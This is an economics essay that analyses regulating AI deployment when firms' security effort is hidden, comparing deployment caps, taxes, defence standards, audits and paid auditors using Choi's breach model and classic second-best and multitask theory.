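If the regulator charges the firm a tax of e√(λθ) for each unit it deploys, which is 1.58 in the worked case, the firm's preferred deployment falls from 1.84 to 0.26, the same level as under the best cap. The tax does not depend on defence, so the firm still spends 0.58 per unit on defence and the breach probability stays at 0.63. The tax and the cap produce the same welfare.

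The cap and the tax differ in who ends up with the money. The capped firm keeps its profit of 0.44, while the taxed firm pays 0.41 in tax and keeps 0.03. The tax revenue equals the expected external harm, so the state could in principle use it to compensate the victims.

The right tax rate equals the external harm from a unit at the level of defense the firm will actually choose. If the regulator instead set the tax at 1.12, the external harm from a unit defended at the first-best level, the firm would deploy 0.72 and welfare would be −0.07.

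The tax and the cap give the same result only because the regulator knows the firm's situation. Suppose the regulator believes that readiness μ is 2, but it is really 2.5, so the best deployment is 0.76. A cap based on the mistaken belief limits deployment to 0.26 and yields welfare of 0.16. Under the tax, the firm expands to 0.76 and welfare is 0.29. If μ is really 1.5, no deployment is worthwhile. The taxed firm stops, but the capped firm still deploys up to its limit. The tax does better in both cases because the external harm per unit doesn't depend on μ. It is still vulnerable to mistakes about λ or e, which enter the tax rate directly.

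### Charging the firm for external losses

The deployment tax differs from the corrective taxes that economists usually recommend. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, defines a corrective tax as a payment equal to the expected harm a party causes. If the bank's tax bill were e · p · L, it would fall whenever the bank improved its defences, and the bank's profit after tax would equal W, so the bank would choose the first-best. But a tax authority needs to know d to calculate p, and a regulator that knew and could use d would have little need for a cap.

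Charging the firm eL after each breach has the same effect on a risk-neutral firm and does not require anyone to observe d. The firm faces losses of (1 + e)λαθ, so it behaves as if λ had doubled from 1.25 to 2.5. It deploys 0.53, spends 0.65 on defence and reduces the breach probability to 0.45. This is the full-liability benchmark applied to Choi's firm, and it fails for the same reasons. At the first-best, a breach costs the firm 1.32 directly and another 1.32 in charges, but its deployment earns only 1.32 after paying for defence, so the charge gives the right incentive only if the firm has at least 1.32 in other assets.

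The tax on deployment is easier to collect than damages because the firm owes a moderate amount every year, whether or not a breach occurs. Shavell gives the example of a firm with assets of $100,000 whose pollution has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 million of harm. The firm could not pay the damages, but it can pay a tax of $10,000. In the worked case the tax takes 0.41 out of an average profit of 0.44. A regulator can therefore collect money from firms that could not pay for a disaster, but the tax does not lead them to defend themselves better if better defence does not lower the bill.

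### Requiring more defence without limiting deployment

Suppose instead that the regulator could dictate defence per unit but left deployment to the firm. If it required the planner's ratio of 1.24, which is the natural standard, the breach probability would fall to 0.45, as at the first-best. But deployment would fall only to 1.65, and welfare would be −0.49.

No stricter or looser standard rescues this policy in the worked case. Write s for one plus the required defence per unit. The firm deploys α = 5 − s − 2.5/s, and welfare is

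W = α[(5 − s)/2 − 3.75/s].

The bracket is positive only if s(5 − s) exceeds 7.5, but s(5 − s) is at most 6.25, at s = 2.5. Welfare is therefore negative whenever the firm deploys anything, so the regulator does best by setting a standard above 3.44 per unit, which makes AI so expensive to defend that the firm gives it up.

A closely related result appears in accident law. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the incentives under the two rules. Strict liability leads an injurer to choose the right amount of both care and activity. Under negligence, an injurer that meets the standard of care owes nothing, so it takes the right care but engages in the activity too often. A driver who obeys every rule of the road still endangers people on each trip and has no reason to make fewer trips. Shavell's later survey adds that this excess activity matters more when more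 harm remains despite proper care.

The firm in Choi's model is in a slightly better position than the careful driver because it still bears its own losses. It ignores only the external loss of 1.12 per unit, which equals the difference between the 1.65 it deploys under the standard and the planner's 0.53. Adding a cap of 0.53 or a tax of 1.12 per unit to the standard would therefore bring deployment down to the planner's level. Each instrument does poorly alone because the firm makes two decisions and each instrument corrects only one.

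### A shortage of powers

The regulator in this model knows θ, μ, λ and e, and can work out the firm's defence from them. As with the factory's maintenance, the regulator would therefore learn nothing new by monitoring defence, and welfare would stay at 0.03. If the regulator could set defence as well as deployment, welfare would rise to 0.14.

Shavell writes that if the state has complete information, liability, regulation, injunctions and corrective taxes can all achieve the best outcome. Choi's regulator has complete information but does not achieve the best outcome. The results are consistent because Choi's regulator, unlike Shavell's state, cannot use its information to regulate precautions.

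Choi doesn't explain why the agency lacks the power, and the remedy depends on the reason. A new statute would be enough if courts could verify defence spending, but if nobody can verify it, the agency could not enforce the statute.

### Why more capable AI can call for less deployment

The result that gives Choi's paper its main theme concerns what happens when the technology improves. One would expect a firm to use a better AI system more widely. In the model, an increase in θ raises the value of each deployed unit by the same amount, but it also raises the cost of security. The net effect on the firm's preferred deployment is

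1 − √(λ/θ) for each unit of extra capability.

This effect is negative whenever θ is below λ, which Choi calls the deployment paradox. The paradox requires λ above 1. Deployment then falls as capability rises from zero to λ, reaches a minimum of μ + 1 − λ, and recovers as capability rises further. It recovers because productivity grows in proportion to θ, while the firm can use defence to keep its security costs growing only with the square root of θ. When λθ is at most 1 and the firm doesn't defend, the effect is 1 − λ.

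External harm widens the range of capability over which deployment should fall. For the planner the range extends to (1 + e)λ. For the regulator that controls only deployment it extends to

((2 + e)/2)² λ.

With λ = 1.25 and e = 1, the three turning points are 1.25 for the firm, 2.5 for the planner and about 2.81 for the regulator. The regulator's is the highest because the firm defends only enough to protect itself. As AI becomes more capable, the planner adds defence to protect everyone who might be hurt, but the regulator has to make up for the firm's weaker defence by cutting deployment.

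| Capability θ | Firm's own choice | Best cap | First-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1.76 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

With λ = 1.25, μ = 2 and e = 1, the firm wants to deploy more as capability rises from 1.25 to 2.81, while the regulator should be tightening the cap on deployment. A regulator that took the firm's wish to deploy more as a sign of safety would loosen the cap instead.

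The paradox also affects whether a firm upgrades to a more capable system. The firm's profit is half the square of its deployment, so profit falls and then recovers along with deployment as capability θ rises. Choi compares an old system with θ = 0.5 and a new one with θ = 2. Firms upgrade if they have the loss severities Choi assigns to retail and industrial companies. With the severity for financial services, the firm earns 1.76 with the old system and 1.69 with the new one, so it keeps the old one even though θ = 2 is past its turning point. Choi calls this the sandboxing trap. In this example, upgrading is profitable for the financial firm only if the new system's θ is above about 2.17.

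A capability of 4 is more than enough for an unregulated firm to choose the new system, but the regulator would still prefer the old one. With the best cap for each system, welfare is 0.78 with the old system (θ = 0.5) and 0.04 with the new one (θ = 4). If the firm knows that the regulator will apply these caps, it also prefers the old system, because it would earn 1.56 under that system's cap of 1.25 and 0.70 under the new system's cap of 0.29. A cap that varies with capability can therefore influence which system a firm chooses as well as how widely the firm uses it.

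These results depend on authority increasing with capability. Choi tests a more general version in which damage grows with θ^γ. Setting γ = 1 gives the basic model, and the paradox disappears at γ = 0. The paradox shrinks if productivity rises faster with capability and grows if damage rises faster. Greater readiness μ raises deployment at every capability level but does not move the turning points.

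### Reducing the damage from a breach

Choi describes caps and similar limits on deployment as fallbacks for when policy cannot directly change a firm's defence and containment, and states that the model does not imply they are the preferred instrument. Choi favours policies that reduce λ, including rules that separate a company's data and systems, rules that give each AI system only the access it needs, standards for containing an intruder, and records of what each system has authority to do. A requirement to spend more on security instead raises d, and may do nothing to stop a breach from spreading.

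The worked case suggests that this preference is reasonable. If better containment cut λ from 1.25 to 0.8 at no cost, the best cap would rise from 0.26 to 1.21 and welfare would rise from 0.03 to 0.73, five times the first-best welfare at the old λ. The regulator would still need the cap, because an unregulated firm with λ = 0.8 would deploy 2.47 and reduce welfare to −0.07.

Firms benefit from reducing λ because breaches hurt them too. But restructuring is expensive, and Choi shows in an extension that when its cost rises steeply, a rational firm may leave much of the problem in place. Choi calls this rational security debt. A fixed cap further weakens the firm's incentive to reduce λ. In the worked case, reducing λ by 0.01 is worth about 0.023 to the unregulated firm but 0.003 under a cap of 0.26, because the capped firm has so little deployment left to protect.

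The regulator can reverse this by tying the cap to containment. If it promises to recalculate the cap whenever λ falls, the same reduction is worth 0.033 to the firm, more than without any regulation, because better containment now also lets the firm deploy more. Choi recommends a similar design, in which firms get broader permission to deploy if they meet conditions on data separation, access and containment. The regulator would have to verify λ, which may be easier than verifying d. An inspector can check how a network is divided in a single visit, whereas monitoring and incident response have to continue every day.

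### How much weight the numbers can bear

Choi takes the values of λ from IBM's 2024 breach costs, scaled so that the global average of $4.88 million equals 1, and does not estimate the parameters from data on AI deployment. This gives λ values of 0.71 for retail (where the average breach was $3.48 million), 1.14 for industrial companies, 1.25 for financial services and 2.00 for healthcare. Choi presents these values as a ranking of industries by severity and says that the location of each threshold depends on the scaling. For example, "the paradox requires λ above 1" puts the threshold at the average breach cost in 2024, but there is no reason damage should begin to outgrow productivity at that cost.

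IBM's newer figures show how much the ordering can change. The global average for 2026 is $4.99 million, and the financial services average is about $6.3 million, which leaves that sector's λ almost unchanged at 1.26. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives an average of $5.50 million for industrial companies, for a λ of 1.10. But Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average* reports that healthcare's average fell to $6.64 million from $7.42 million a year earlier, and Choi's 2024 figure was $9.77 million. Healthcare's λ would now be 1.33 instead of 2.00, and its predicted private deployment at θ = 2 would be 1.74 instead of 1.00.

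The average fell by a third in two years, which fits poorly with Choi's description of the quantity as slow to change. Hospitals may have improved their containment, but the average also depends on which organisations suffered breaches and took part in the study. The figures cover data breaches in general, most of which did not come through the victim's own AI systems.

The external shares are not based on data. Choi assigns 0.3 to retail, 0.5 to industrial companies, 1.0 to financial services and 1.5 to healthcare, and these choices largely determine how strict the caps are. For financial services, the best cap is 1.05 if e is 0.5, 0.26 if e is 1, and zero if e is above about 1.16. For healthcare, Choi's formula gives a cap of zero with either the old or the new value of λ, but a regulator could not responsibly ban AI in hospitals on the basis of an assumed share.

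The finding that a cap leaves the breach probability unchanged depends on the contest formula, in which doubling both deployment and defence has no effect on that probability. Choi also considers the case where openings multiply faster than deployment, replacing α in the formula with α raised to a power β above 1. This might happen because the firm must guard every opening while an attacker needs only one. The breach probability then rises with deployment. With β = 2 and λθ = 2.5, cutting deployment from 1 to 0.25 halves the breach probability, from 0.63 to 0.32. A cap would then reduce the amount of AI deployed and also make the remaining AI safer, so the basic model may understate the effect of caps.

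The model also assumes that the attacker does not respond to what the firm deploys. Choi expects that the paradox would widen if attackers became more capable along with the firm's AI. In IBM's 2026 study, attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, an increase of 56 per cent in a year. The model leaves out the use of AI for defence, and including it might narrow the paradox. Companies in the IBM study that used AI and automation in their security operations had breach costs almost $2 million lower on average, though such companies may be better run in other ways.

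The model covers a single period, so it cannot show a firm accepting less deployment today to build better controls for later. It has only one kind of deployment, although a bank could respond to a cap by dropping its harmless uses of AI and keeping the profitable ones that have access to payments. It also has only one firm, with no rival that might force it to adopt a new system by adopting one first.

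Choi proposes testing the central assumption by comparing how firms with high and low breach losses change their deployment as AI improves, using separate measures of capability, authority and the quality of controls. If high-loss firms with weak controls steadily expanded their use of AI as it improved, the deployment paradox would not describe them.

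## Whether the second-best limit is stricter than the first-best one

In Choi's financial-services case, a regulator that cannot control defence should allow about half as much deployment as a planner who can. A regulator with less control over safety should permit less activity if defence grows in step with activity, but not necessarily if a firm has to reach a certain size before defence is worthwhile.

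### The effect of one more unit of activity

Let H(α, d) be the firm's own expected loss from accidents. Outsiders then lose eH, and welfare is W = π − eH. The regulator sets α and the firm answers with its best response, d\*(α). Allowing slightly more activity changes welfare by

π_α − e·H_α − e·H_d·d\*′(α).

A subscript marks the rate of change with respect to that variable, with the other held fixed, and d\*′(α) is the extra defence the firm buys per extra unit of activity. To first order, the change in defence has no effect on the firm's own profit, because the firm has already chosen the most profitable level.

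The term π_α is what the firm gains from another unit of activity, and it is zero at the level the firm would choose for itself. The term e·H_α is the extra harm that unit does to outsiders if the firm's total defence stays the same.

The last term accounts for how defence changes with activity. H_d is negative because defence reduces losses, so if the firm defends more as it grows, the whole term, with its minus sign, is a benefit to outsiders. In that case, when the regulator cuts activity, outsiders face less of it but lose some of the defence that protected them from what remains.

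If defence costs 1 per unit, the firm buys defence until the last unit saves the firm 1. That unit saves outsiders e, so the last term equals e·d\*′(α). In the financial-services case, where e is 1, another unit of deployment would raise outsiders' losses by 2.16 if total defence stayed fixed. But the firm adds 0.58 units of defence, which reduces those losses by 0.58. The net increase is 1.58, which is the rate of the best deployment tax.

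Limiting a company's activity can also improve its defence. If the same engineers build its products and check their safety, rapid growth may pull them away from checking. The case for a limit would then be stronger than one based on direct harm alone.

### When defence grows in step with activity

Suppose that doubling both activity and defence doubles the firm's expected loss. Write x for defence per unit of activity, h(x) for the firm's expected loss per unit and B(α) for the benefit of the activity. The firm's profit is

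π = B(α) − α[x + h(x)].

The firm picks the x that minimises x + h(x), whatever limit the regulator sets. At that x, each unit of activity costs society c_S = x + (1 + e)h(x), which includes defence and everyone's losses. A planner would pick the x that minimises this social cost, and the minimum is c_F. The planner could choose the same x as the firm, so c_S cannot be below c_F.

Now let α_F be the planner's activity level, which maximises B(α) − c_Fα, and α_S the regulator's, which maximises B(α) − c_Sα. Each is at least as good as the other under its own cost:

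B(α_F) − c_Fα_F ≥ B(α_S) − c_Fα_S

B(α_S) − c_Sα_S ≥ B(α_F) − c_Sα_F.

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the benefits leaves

(c_S − c_F)(α_F − α_S) ≥ 0.

If c_S is above c_F, α_S cannot exceed α_F. If the costs are equal, the regulator and the planner face the same problem. The second-best limit is therefore never looser than the first-best one. In Choi's model, this ordering follows from the particular formulas, but the proof here does not depend on the shape of B or h, so it covers many other models too.

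In the financial-services case, c_F is 3.47 and c_S is 3.74. The marginal benefit of deployment is 4 − α, so the first-best limit is 0.53 and the second-best limit is 0.26. The gap, (√(1 + e) − 1)²√(λθ), shrinks quickly as the external share e falls. With e at 0.1 instead of 1, the limits are 1.683 and 1.680, while the unregulated firm would deploy 1.84. When the externality is small, a regulator could therefore use the first-best limit with almost no loss.

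### When one defence protects the whole business

A similar argument works without proportional scaling. Let G(α) be the welfare lost at activity level α because the firm, rather than a planner, chooses the defence. The regulator maximises the planner's welfare minus G(α), so it should allow no more activity than the planner would if G rises with activity, and no less if G falls. Under proportional scaling, G(α) is (c_S − c_F)α, which never falls as activity rises.

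Some kinds of defence do not scale this way. A monitoring centre may watch a hundred servers for little more than it costs to watch ten. In a hypothetical case, each additional unit of spending on such a centre removes the same fraction of the remaining loss, so that H = α·exp(−d). When α is above 1, the firm spends ln α on defence, and its expected loss is 1 at any size. If the firm doubles from 10 units to 20, it spends 0.69 more on defence, and outsiders are no worse off.

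In this case, the extra defence exactly cancels the direct harm from growth, and G is constant at e − ln(1 + e). As long as activity stays above 1, the planner, the regulator and the firm all prefer the same level. A modest cap that leaves activity above 1 would cost the firm money without reducing the harm to outsiders. Only a cap below 1, where the firm stops defending, would reduce that harm.

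### An example in which the limit should be looser

Defence can also be something the firm either has or lacks. In another invented example, a company stores α thousand tonnes of gas beside a town, which brings it 3.5α − α²/2. Without patrols, leaks cost the company and the town an average of 1 each per thousand tonnes. A night patrol costs 4, however much gas there is, and prevents all of this harm. The regulator can measure the gas but cannot tell whether anyone patrols.

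With patrols, welfare is 3.5α − α²/2 − 4. It is highest at the first-best storage level of 3.5 thousand tonnes, where it equals 2.125. But patrols cost the company 4 and save it only 1 per thousand tonnes, so it will not patrol unless it stores at least 4 thousand tonnes. If the regulator sets storage at 3.5 thousand tonnes, the company does not patrol, and welfare is −0.875.

| Arrangement | Gas stored | Patrols | Company's profit | Town's expected loss | Welfare |
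|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 2.5 | No | 3.125 | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Best level without patrols | 1.5 | No | 2.625 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| First-best storage, company decides on patrols | 3.5 | No | 2.625 | 3.5 | −0.875 |
| Second-best | 4 | Yes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| First-best | 3.5 | Yes | 2.125 | 0 | 2.125 |

The second-best limit is 4, where the company is indifferent between patrolling and not patrolling, so a cautious regulator would ask for slightly more. Society stores 0.5 more gas than is ideal and gives up 0.125 of welfare in exchange for the patrols. In terms of G, the loss from the company's choice of defence grows to almost 4 as storage approaches 4, then drops to zero.

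A regulator that improved its policy in small steps would not find this outcome. Below 4, a small change in storage has no effect on patrols, so the last term in the general condition is zero and the condition reduces to 1.5 − α. Starting from the unregulated level of 2.5, the regulator would tighten the limit to 1.5 and stop there. To find the outcome, it has to compare the best defended level directly with the best undefended one.

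Choi's regulator never faces this choice, because no limit on deployment can change whether that firm defends. But in the gas example, the scale of the activity determines whether there is any defence.

### The power to require more activity

A cap cannot produce the second-best in this example, because the company wants to store only 2.5 and a cap of 4 would not affect it. The regulator needs the power to set a minimum, for instance through a licence to store either 4 or nothing. The company would accept because it earns 2, provided it could not earn more elsewhere. A bonus of 1.125 for reaching 4 would also be enough. A subsidy on every unit works less well. The lowest rate that makes patrols worthwhile is 1 per unit, and at that rate the company expands to 4.5 and welfare is 1.625. If the regulator can only set a cap, the best cap is 1.5, which is far stricter than the first-best limit.

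Requiring more of a dangerous activity is also risky when the regulator is unsure what defence costs. If patrols turn out to cost 4.2, a company that must store 4 will not patrol, and welfare will be −2. A cap of 1.5 guarantees welfare of 1.125, so the regulator should require 4 only if it is at least 78 per cent sure that the company will patrol.

The result also depends on patrols costing between 3.5 and 4.5, a fairly narrow range in which the second-best limit is looser than the planner's. If patrols cost less than 3, the company patrols without any regulation. Between 3 and 3.5, requiring it to store 3.5 achieves the first-best. Between 4.5 and 5, the second-best limit is stricter than the planner's, at 1.5 against 3.5, because making patrols worthwhile for the company would require too much storage. Above 5, the planner would not pay for patrols either, and both limits are 1.5.

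An ordinary cap set at the first-best level can also be too strict. Suppose the benefit in the example is instead 6.5α − α²/2, and patrols halve the losses rather than ending them, cutting the company's expected loss from 2 to 1 per thousand tonnes and the town's from 4 to 2. The unregulated company now stores 5.5 thousand tonnes and patrols. The planner would still choose 3.5 thousand tonnes with patrols, for a welfare of 2.125.

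If the regulator caps storage at 3.5, the company drops its patrols. The town's expected loss rises from 11 to 14, even though over a third less gas is stored beside it, and welfare falls from 0.125 to −4.375. A cap of 4 preserves the patrols, reduces the town's loss to 8 and gives welfare of 2. Here the regulator needs no unusual powers. It only has to keep the cap high enough that the company still finds defence worth buying.

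### The theory of the second best

These results belong to the theory of second best, which Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, links to a 1956 article by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. By their theorem, when one of the conditions for an optimum cannot hold, the best attainable outcome may require departing from the other conditions too. Here, the planner wants both the right defence and the right level of activity. Once the firm chooses the wrong defence, the level of activity the planner originally wanted is no longer the natural target. The theorem does not give the direction of the departure, so the limit can be stricter in one example and looser in another.

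Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, summarises the lesson that the welfare effect of a policy change depends on its context. Lipsey was answering the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who had argued that a government that can reach neither the first-best nor the second-best should, under quite general conditions, satisfy the first-best conditions one at a time. The examples here show that the planner's limit can be a poor default. It wipes out the gains from AI deployment in the financial-services case, and it makes the gas company stop its patrols. The examples do not refute Ng, however, because their regulators know enough to find the second-best.

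*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* makes a broader objection, describing the theory as "filling imaginary economic boxes". The phrase recalls J. H. Clapham's 1922 complaint about how economists used increasing and decreasing returns. The complaint is partly fair here, since the right limit depends on the returns to scale in defence, and a regulator that cannot observe defence may not know them. Anonymous surveys might still show whether small firms spend as much per unit as large ones, even if no agency could prove what any single firm spends.

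### Acting on a related good

Tax economists have studied a closely related problem. Correcting a harmful form of consumption perfectly would generally require a different tax rate for each person. If that is impractical, the government can tax the harmful good at a common rate, or it can tax or subsidize goods that people use with it or instead of it. Green and Sheshinski (1976), in *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities*, found that the best policy may rely entirely on these related goods even when a direct tax is available, although they also list cases in which the direct tax alone is best.

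Sempere (2000), who surveys this work in *Optimal Tax Rules, Pigou Taxation, and the "Double Dividend"*, adds that the best policy sometimes subsidises a complement of the harmful good, which is a good people tend to consume along with it. According to Sempere, Wijkander (1985) developed these results further in *Correcting externalities through taxes on/subsidies to related goods*.

A limit on deployment is an indirect remedy of this kind, as is a charge on the computing power that AI developers use. The regulator would like to reward defence, which benefits outsiders, but can only act on deployment. If the firm buys more defence as it deploys more, the two are complements, and the regulator can obtain more defence by encouraging deployment. But deployment also causes harm of its own. The benefit of the extra defence outweighs that harm in the gas example, where the defence consists of patrols,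 but not in the financial-services case.

### Courts that see care but not activity

Under the negligence rule in Shavell's 1980 article, the court controls only how much care injurers take, the reverse of a deployment limit, which controls only the level of activity. Careful injurers owe nothing, so they do too much of the activity. Shavell shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, the best standard then demands more care than a planner would choose.

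Suppose a haulier gains 10y − y²/2 from making y trips. Care of x per trip costs x and reduces the expected harm to other people to 9/(1 + x) per trip. The planner would choose care of 2 and five trips, which gives welfare of 12.5. If the court sets the standard at 2, the haulier makes eight trips, and welfare is 8. The best standard is about 2.7, at which the haulier makes 7.3 trips and welfare rises to 8.9.

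At a standard of 2, a little more care costs as much as it saves on each trip. A stricter standard is beneficial only because it makes each trip more expensive, which leads the haulier to make fewer trips. If care were a single fixed expense, a stricter standard would not discourage trips in this way. It would still be worthwhile, because the expense would protect people on more trips than the planner would have allowed.

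A court can therefore be more confident than a regulator that controls only deployment about whether to be stricter or more lenient than the planner. When the court demands more care, the injurer usually does less of the activity, which helps. But a firm told to reduce its activity usually buys less defence, which hurts, so the regulator has to know how large this response is before it can tell whether its limit should be above or below the planner's.

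Shavell observes that parties will tend to make poor choices about anything the standard omits, whether that is their level of activity or a firm's research into safer technology. He thinks courts leave activity out because they would struggle to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. Any regulator that caps deployment has to make this kind of decision. Shavell also reports A. Mitchell Polinsky's point that including activity in each firm's standard would not be enough, because too many firms would enter the industry. A separate cap on each firm has the same weakness unless the regulator also limits the number of firms.

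## Standards, tests and audits when effort is partly visible

Most regulators can see some of a firm's safety work. An inspector can count fire extinguishers, read a log of software updates or ask for a test result, but nobody can check how hard the staff look for faults that aren't on any checklist. The regulator can require or reward the work it sees, instead of relying only on fines for accidents or limits on deployment. The firm may then change how much unseen work it does.

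### Rewarding visible work

Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1991, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Take the case of two tasks, where v is the effort the regulator can measure and u the effort it cannot. The regulator pays the firm k for each unit of v. Let C(v, u) be what the effort costs the firm, less whatever the firm gains from its own safety. The firm expands each kind of effort until another unit is no longer worthwhile, so that

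C_v = k and C_u = 0.

If a higher k leads the firm to add a unit of v, the second condition must still hold, so u changes by −C_vu/C_uu. C_uu is positive because each extra unit of unseen effort costs more than the last, so the direction of the change depends on C_vu, which measures how visible work affects the cost of an extra unit of unseen effort. If the same engineers do both, more of one makes the other costlier, and the reward reduces unseen effort. If the visible work is keeping good logs, which make odd events easier to investigate, the reward increases both.

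Let B_v and B_u be the value to outsiders of a unit of each kind of effort. With r as the firm's dislike of risk and σ² as the noise in the measurement, the best reward is

k = (B_v − B_u·C_vu/C_uu) / (1 + rσ²(C_vv − C_vu²/C_uu)).

The numerator subtracts the value of the unseen work that the firm gives up. If the two tasks don't affect each other, C_vu is zero and the formula has the same form as Holmström's one-task formula for the agent's share.

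In an invented example, a risk-neutral firm gains 3 from each unit of visible effort v or unseen effort u, and its effort costs it (v² + u² + vu)/2. Without a reward, it supplies 2 units of each. If the regulator pays 1.5 for each visible unit, the firm supplies 4 visible units and only 1 unseen one. Suppose that outsiders gain 1 from each visible unit and 3 from each unseen unit. The reward then doubles visible effort but reduces the outsiders' benefit from 8 to 7. The formula gives a best reward of −0.5, which is a tax on visible safety work. If the regulator cannot sensibly impose such a tax, it should at least not reward that work.

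Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a principal may do best with weak incentives, or none, on tasks it can measure well if important unmeasured tasks compete for the agent's attention. They also noted that the principal can get more of the unmeasured work by restricting activities that compete with it. A limit on deployment does this when rapid growth would pull engineers away from safety checks.

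### When a higher security standard lowers security

A mandatory standard has much the same effect as a reward, since it makes the firm do more of the visible work than it would choose to. *Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security* (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2016) studies a firm with two security controls when the regulator can set a minimum for only one. *Security Standardization for Social Welfare in the Presence of Unverifiable Control* (Lee, 2017) uses the example of firewalls, the filters between a company's network and the outside. An agency can verify how often outsiders review the firewall's rules, but not how much effort managers put into running it.

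The result depends on whether the two controls are serial or parallel. Serial controls guard the same entrance, so an attacker has to defeat both. Parallel controls guard different entrances, so defeating either one is enough. The regulator announces its standard, the firm chooses its effort on both controls, and then attacks arrive.

Lee and colleagues add that compliance can reduce a firm's liability after a breach, because the firm can cite the standard in its defence. If v is now the share of attacks that the visible control stops and D is the damage the firm would otherwise bear, a breach costs the firm (1 − δv)D, where δ measures how much compliance protects the firm from liability.

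In the serial case, an attack succeeds with probability (1 − v)(1 − u), where u is the share that the hidden control stops of the attacks that reach it. A stricter standard means that fewer attacks reach the hidden control, and it lowers what a breach costs the firm. Both effects make the hidden control less valuable to the firm, so u falls as v rises. Security falls overall if

(1 − v) × (the fall in u per unit of v) > 1 − u.

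The left-hand side is the loss from a weaker hidden control, and the right-hand side is the direct gain from a stronger visible one. The *Electronic Companion to "Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security"* uses an assumption about the shape of the cost curve to prove where a stricter standard reduces security. A standard below the level the firm would choose anyway changes nothing. If there is a harmful range, it starts at that level and ends at a threshold above which a stricter standard improves security again. The threshold is higher for firms that have more to lose from a breach.

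An invented example shows how wide the harmful range can be. Suppose D is 50 and δ is 0.5, so that perfect compliance would halve the firm's loss. Stopping a share u of attacks costs −ln(1 − u) − u with the hidden control and seven times as much with the visible one. Without regulation, the firm sets the visible control to stop about 20 per cent of attacks.

| Attacks the visible control stops | Share of the rest the hidden control stops | Firm's loss from a breach | Chance that an attack succeeds |
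|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no standard) | 97.3% | 45 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 94.9% | 37.5 | 2.5% |
| 80% | 85.7% | 30 | 2.9% |
| 95% | 56.8% | 26.25 | 2.2% |
| 99% | 20.2% | 25.25 | 0.8% |

With these cost curves, a stricter standard lowers security whenever δD(1 − v)² is above 1, which here is true for standards up to 80 per cent. The standard must exceed 95 per cent before attackers succeed less often than they would with no standard. If compliance gave the firm no legal protection, a standard of 80 per cent would cut the attackers' success rate slightly, from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent. The legal protection therefore causes the fall in security in this example, although with other cost curves security can fall without it.

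In the parallel case, the system is safe only if both controls hold, so a stronger visible control makes the hidden one more worthwhile. The companion's proofs show that security can fall only if δ is above a certain level and the standard is above both a threshold and 1/(2δ). The standard cannot exceed 1, so δ must be more than a half for this to happen. In the example, with D at 50 and δ at 0.9, the harmful range covers only standards above about 98 per cent.

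Using a simpler model, Lee finds that the regulator should set a lower standard in the serial case, and a higher one in the parallel case, than a regulator that ignored the hidden control would. A regulator therefore needs to know whether the hidden work backs up the visible work or protects something else.

There is some evidence that firms behave this way. Lee cites research by Miller and Tucker, who found that companies that adopted encryption software had more publicised data losses because they became careless about other protections. *Compliance Cautions* (2020), a study of security standards, reports that auditors certified the retailer Target under the payment-card industry's standard in September 2013, two months before a massive data breach. The breach shows that a certified firm can still have serious weaknesses, although one case cannot show that the standard made Target less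 secure.

### How often to audit

A standard changes behaviour only if the firm expects to pay for ignoring it. Suppose an auditor discovers a violation with probability q, and the firm then pays a penalty F. A risk-neutral firm complies if

qF ≥ the cost of complying − the cost of the firm's best alternative.

Suppose the regulator now requires the firm with assets of 25 and an accident probability of 1/(1+d) to exert the efficient effort of 9. Complying costs the firm an average of 11.5, of which 9 is effort and 2.5 is damages, while its preferred effort of 4 costs an average of 9. Ignoring the standard therefore saves it 2.5, so with a penalty of 25, a detection probability of 0.1 is enough to deter it.

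Fines on accidents could not induce this effort, but an audit penalty can, because the expected penalty only has to exceed what the firm saves by not complying, however large the harm is. Compliance lowers the total cost to society from 24 to 19 per firm. If audits always detect violations, the regulator needs to audit one firm in ten, so audits are worthwhile if each costs less than 50.

This calculation assumes that the fine does not reduce what the firm has left to pay victims. In reality, a firm that has lost its 25 to the regulator has nothing more to lose in an accident, which makes violation more attractive. If the audit comes before any accident and the fine takes everything, the necessary detection probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.126.

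Poorer firms are harder to deter, because they save more by violating the standard and have less to lose. If the fine takes all of a firm's assets A, the detection probability has to be at least

(10 − √A)² / (10A).

For assets of 9, this is 54 per cent. For assets below about 5.8, it is above 100 per cent, so the firm would violate the standard even if it were certain to be caught. The regulator would then need another power, such as refusing the firm a licence.

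The probability of detection, q, depends on how often auditors visit and how often they recognise a violation when they do. If they visit a quarter of firms each year and recognise a violation in 40 per cent of visits to violators, q is 0.1. False accusations weaken deterrence, because deterrence depends on how much compliance lowers a firm's chance of a fine. If auditors wrongly fine 5 per cent of compliant firms, they have to fine 15 per cent of violators to deter as strongly as they would with a q of 0.1 and no false accusations.

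Audits deter neglect least when the firm can predict them. According to *Compliance Cautions*, many organisations do the required work just before an audit and then neglect it until the next one. If the firm knows the date, q is high on that day and zero on all others. Random visits solve this problem for work that leaves no trace, and records that are hard to forge afterwards help with work that does.

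### Paying the auditors

A regulator may lack the expertise to audit the most advanced AI systems, so some scholars propose that governments license private auditors and require companies to use them. The government then has the same problem with the auditors as with the companies, since it can't easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model how the government should pay the auditors.

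An auditor chooses whether to invest in good methods, and investing lowers its payoff by 1. A high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company with some probability, 60 per cent in the main example, and a low-quality one never does. AI companies racing for a prize see how good their auditor is and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. An unsafe company moves faster but risks a disaster that would lose it the prize, and it has to slow down if the auditor catches it.

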